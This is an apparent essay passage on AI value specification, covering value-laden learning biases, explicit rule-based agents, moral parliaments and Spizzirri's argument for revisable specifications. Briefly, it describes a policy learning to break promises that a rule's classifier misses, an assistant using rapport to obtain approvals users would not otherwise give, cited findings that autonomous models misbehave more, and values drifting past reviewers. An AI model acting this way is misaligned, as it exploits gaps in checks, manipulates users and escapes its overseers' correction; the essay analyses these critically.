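Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from underdetermination. Sterkenburg examines Johnson's argument that even an idealised learning algorithm can't be free of values. Every algorithm needs some bias, and Johnson argues that nobody can choose one without relying on social or ethical values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials overlooked differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as typical simplified the analysis, but women received doses that were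 too high. She adds that an acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. A program that recognises people can be allowed more mistakes if it controls office lights than if it steers a car.

Sterkenburg considers some of these arguments "too quick". The need for an assumption doesn't show that the reasons for it are ethical, since designers also have *epistemic* reasons for their choices, which concern getting the right answer. He adds that although someone's values led to every machine learning project, and so are among the causes of every later choice, it doesn't follow that those values were the reason for a particular design. He still agrees with much of the conclusion, because putting epistemic considerations into practice inevitably brings in other value judgments.

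His caution also applies to the results about inferring rewards. They show that a system needs assumptions about people, some of which are psychological. A psychologist could investigate whether a reminder works on Priya's memory or her wishes, but would also need to make assumptions. Whether her forgetting counts as a mistake is closer to a value judgment, but that judgment can still refer to her own standards. None of these assumptions requires a view on whether only consequences matter.

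Designers find it hard to avoid a theoretical stance later, when they must specify what the system does with the values it has inferred. If Priya wants to talk and her mother wants to be left alone, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count. Underdetermination is therefore a strong argument for building in assumptions, but a weaker one for adopting a complete moral theory.

### The case for strong assumptions

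If designers can't avoid assumptions, they could make strong ones openly, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose that whether an action is permissible may depend on ten yes/no features. There are then 1,024 kinds of action and $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Now assume that each feature is required, forbidden or ignored, and that an action is permissible exactly when it has all the required features and none of the forbidden ones. That leaves $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules.

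If all the rules have equal weight, the guarantee that Wilson discusses gives the number of examples a learner needs to be 95% sure that a rule that fits every example errs on at most 10% of new cases. The learner needs about 36,000 examples without the assumption and 700 with it. This difference is important because moral judgments from careful people are expensive to collect.

Explicit assumptions can also be inspected. A *reason-based agent* stores moral considerations as separate rules with priorities among them. One rule might be that promising to do something is a reason to do it, and another that a person's being in danger is a reason to help. If the agent walks past a drowning child to keep a dinner appointment, a supervisor can correct it by ranking the second rule above the first. Anyone can read the correction and object to it. In a *hybrid* design, a learned policy proposes actions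 and explicit rules block some of them, so designers need to write rules only for matters they feel sure about.

These designs move part of the problem to recognising when a rule applies. A rule about promises works only if the system can recognise a promise, which usually requires a learned classifier. If the classifier misses 5% of promises, a rule against breaking promises leaves 50 in every 1,000 unprotected, and inspecting the rule won't reveal the gap. Training on benefit may even steer the policy towards breaking those 50, since doing so brings no veto.

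Strong assumptions also fail wherever the theory behind them is wrong. If danger always outranks promises, the agent will break an important promise to prevent a scraped knee. Supervisors can add an exception for minor dangers, but they then have to define "minor", and each exception removes some of the simplicity that let the agent learn from less data. A hard bias is worse here than a soft one because the agent can't learn the exception from any number of corrections.

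Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, has a more basic worry that mistakes in the formal concepts of value and rationality may go unnoticed. A wrong number in a reward function eventually produces a bad prediction, but a wrong concept can affect which predictions researchers count as bad. For example, a model that defines rationality as maximising a reward has to treat Priya's forgetting to call either as something she wanted or as an error, and neither label describes a daughter who feels she ought to call and half hopes to forget.

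Zhi-Xuan therefore recommends drawing on a wider range of philosophical traditions. Confucian ethics, for example, emphasizes roles such as parent and child, so it might draw attention to what Priya owes her mother, which a list of outcomes and preferences could leave out. This is a good way to find missing concepts, but it doesn't reduce the need for assumptions. Adding traditions adds hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, and somebody still has to translate each into a form a system can use.

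### A parliament of moral views

Designers who can't decide between moral theories might use several. Dale and Saad propose a *moral parliament*, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates decide what to do. This approach doesn't require any single theory to be correct, and a theory that most people reject can still have some influence.

The outcome depends on the parliament's rules. Suppose a system gives 60% of its credence to a view that counts only benefit and 40% to one that counts only promises. It faces two choices from an earlier example. In the first, breaking a promise in order to go to a concert gains 10 units of benefit. In the second, breaking a promise in order to save a drowning child gains 1,000.

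| Rule for combining the views | Concert | Drowning child |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | break the promise | break it |
| Weighted average, broken promise costs 20 | keep the promise | break it |
| Weighted average, broken promise costs 2,000 | keep the promise | keep it |
| Bargaining across both choices | keep the promise | break it |

Under a majority vote, the larger group always wins, so the other 40% has no influence. A weighted average avoids this by comparing $0.6$ times the benefit with $0.4$ times the penalty for breaking a promise. But the penalty has to be in the same units as the benefit, and neither view provides a way to convert between them. A penalty of 20 gives the answers most people would accept, but with a penalty of 2,000 the average favors keeping the promise even though the child drowns.

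The delegates can bargain without an exchange rate if they negotiate as though a lottery, with odds of 60 to 40 in favor of the benefit delegates, would decide each choice they couldn't agree on. Without a deal, the promise delegates can expect to save $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ promises, and the benefit delegates can expect to gain $0.6 \times 1{,}010 = 606$ units. Both sides prefer to keep the concert promise and break the other one, because this saves one promise and gains 1,000 units.

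This is an attractive result, but the decision about the concert depends on the other item on the agenda. If the concert were the only choice, the delegates would have nothing to trade, and the lottery would probably select breaking the promise. As with a Borda count, whoever decides which options to consider together can influence the result.

Someone also has to draw up the list of theories, and leaving one off is a hard bias against it. It isn't clear what should change the credences either. Human verdicts could serve as evidence, as they did for the learner that gave the benefit rule a weight of 0.7, but this assumes that a theory is more likely to be true if it agrees with people's judgments. A utilitarian who thinks most people are wrong about promises would reject that assumption. A parliament therefore assumes less about what is right than a single theory does, but it needs assumptions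 about procedure that are just as open to dispute.

### Keeping a specification open to revision

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that the danger comes from keeping a specification fixed, whether its assumptions are strong or weak. The argument combines three familiar problems: facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose; human values conflict and have no common measure; and capable systems change the world in which people wrote the specification, so its concepts no longer fit.

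Spizzirri mainly argues that the usual remedy for each difficulty relies on something that another difficulty rules out. Richer data about people's choices would still contain conflicts that have no stable resolution. Researchers might keep several objectives separate instead of weighing them in advance, but the meaning of those objectives changes as AI systems spread. His argument covers only the known remedies, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

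Consent is one of his examples. At training time, it means that a user explicitly approves an action. If the assistant later becomes part of people's lives and builds an emotional rapport with them, they may approve things they otherwise never would, and the specification would still count this as consent.

Spizzirri distinguishes four things that developers can close: a model's parameters, its objective, human oversight of it and the concepts it uses to interpret values. He calls a system closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its parameters continue to change. He argues that regular retraining isn't enough, because it "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". An open system would revise its values, including the concepts that express them, through continuing interaction with people. His concern is with autonomous systems, and he accepts closed specifications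 for limited tools that people monitor.

The argument is strongest where a specification's vocabulary goes out of date, as in the diamond example, and less convincing about consent. Lawyers recognised undue influence long before chatbots existed, and a model trained on text about it could apply the idea to its own behaviour. A short written principle may therefore be more flexible than its wording suggests.

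Spizzirri also cites findings that leading models misbehave more often when they have tools and autonomy than ordinary evaluations would suggest. This fits his account, but there was no open system for comparison, so the findings can't show that closure was the cause.

The hardest question for his proposal is how anyone would recognise a good revision. Suppose a system reduces the weight it gives to promises by 2% at each revision. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one will probably see nothing to worry about, but after 50 revisions promises will have 36% of their original weight. A reviewer who compares each version with the first, and allows a loss of at most 10%, will stop the process at the sixth revision. But the first version then acts as a fixed standard, which the proposal was meant to avoid. If the original weight was too high, the reviewer will also have prevented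 an improvement.

Spizzirri acknowledges much of this. Values might drift in ways that people can't detect, someone might manipulate the process, and checking an open system would be at least as hard as checking a closed one. The monitoring arrangements would themselves be a specification that could become fixed. He replies that such risks are easier to manage because people can watch the process and intervene, as they do with children's moral development. But parents and psychologists judge a child's progress by some idea of how adults should behave. Children also develop slowly, among adults who can usually overrule them, which may not be true of an advanced AI system.

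### Where the views part

Each proposal to weaken one built-in assumption strengthens another. If several moral theories vote on what a system should do, the system depends less on any one theory but more on the voting rule. Leaving a specification open to revision reduces its dependence on today's values, but the process for revising it then matters more. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which assumptions should be strong, rather than whether assumptions should be strong or weak in general.

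One dispute is about whether people would notice a mistake. The case for explicit rules depends on readers objecting to bad ones. Zhi-Xuan's warning applies when the readers share the mistake, as researchers trained in the same concepts might. This could be partly tested by having reviewers from several philosophical traditions examine the same specification. The faults that only one group found would indicate how much the others had missed.

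Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can settle conflicts between values in advance. Designers of reason-based agents and parliaments think they can write down a priority or a procedure and correct it when it goes wrong. Spizzirri thinks the right resolution depends on the context and has to stay open to revision, so even a good procedure will eventually give the wrong answer.

The deepest disagreement is over whose judgment should prevail when a system's later values conflict with its original ones. People who see the change as learning will want the system to keep its new values, while people who see it as drift will want to restore the old ones, even though both groups may be looking at the same behaviour. The stakes depend on whether they can still reverse the change after seeing its effects. An open specification is a reasonable experiment if they can, but if they can't, even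 someone who expects today's values to look mistaken in fifty years has a reason to keep a few firm limits.
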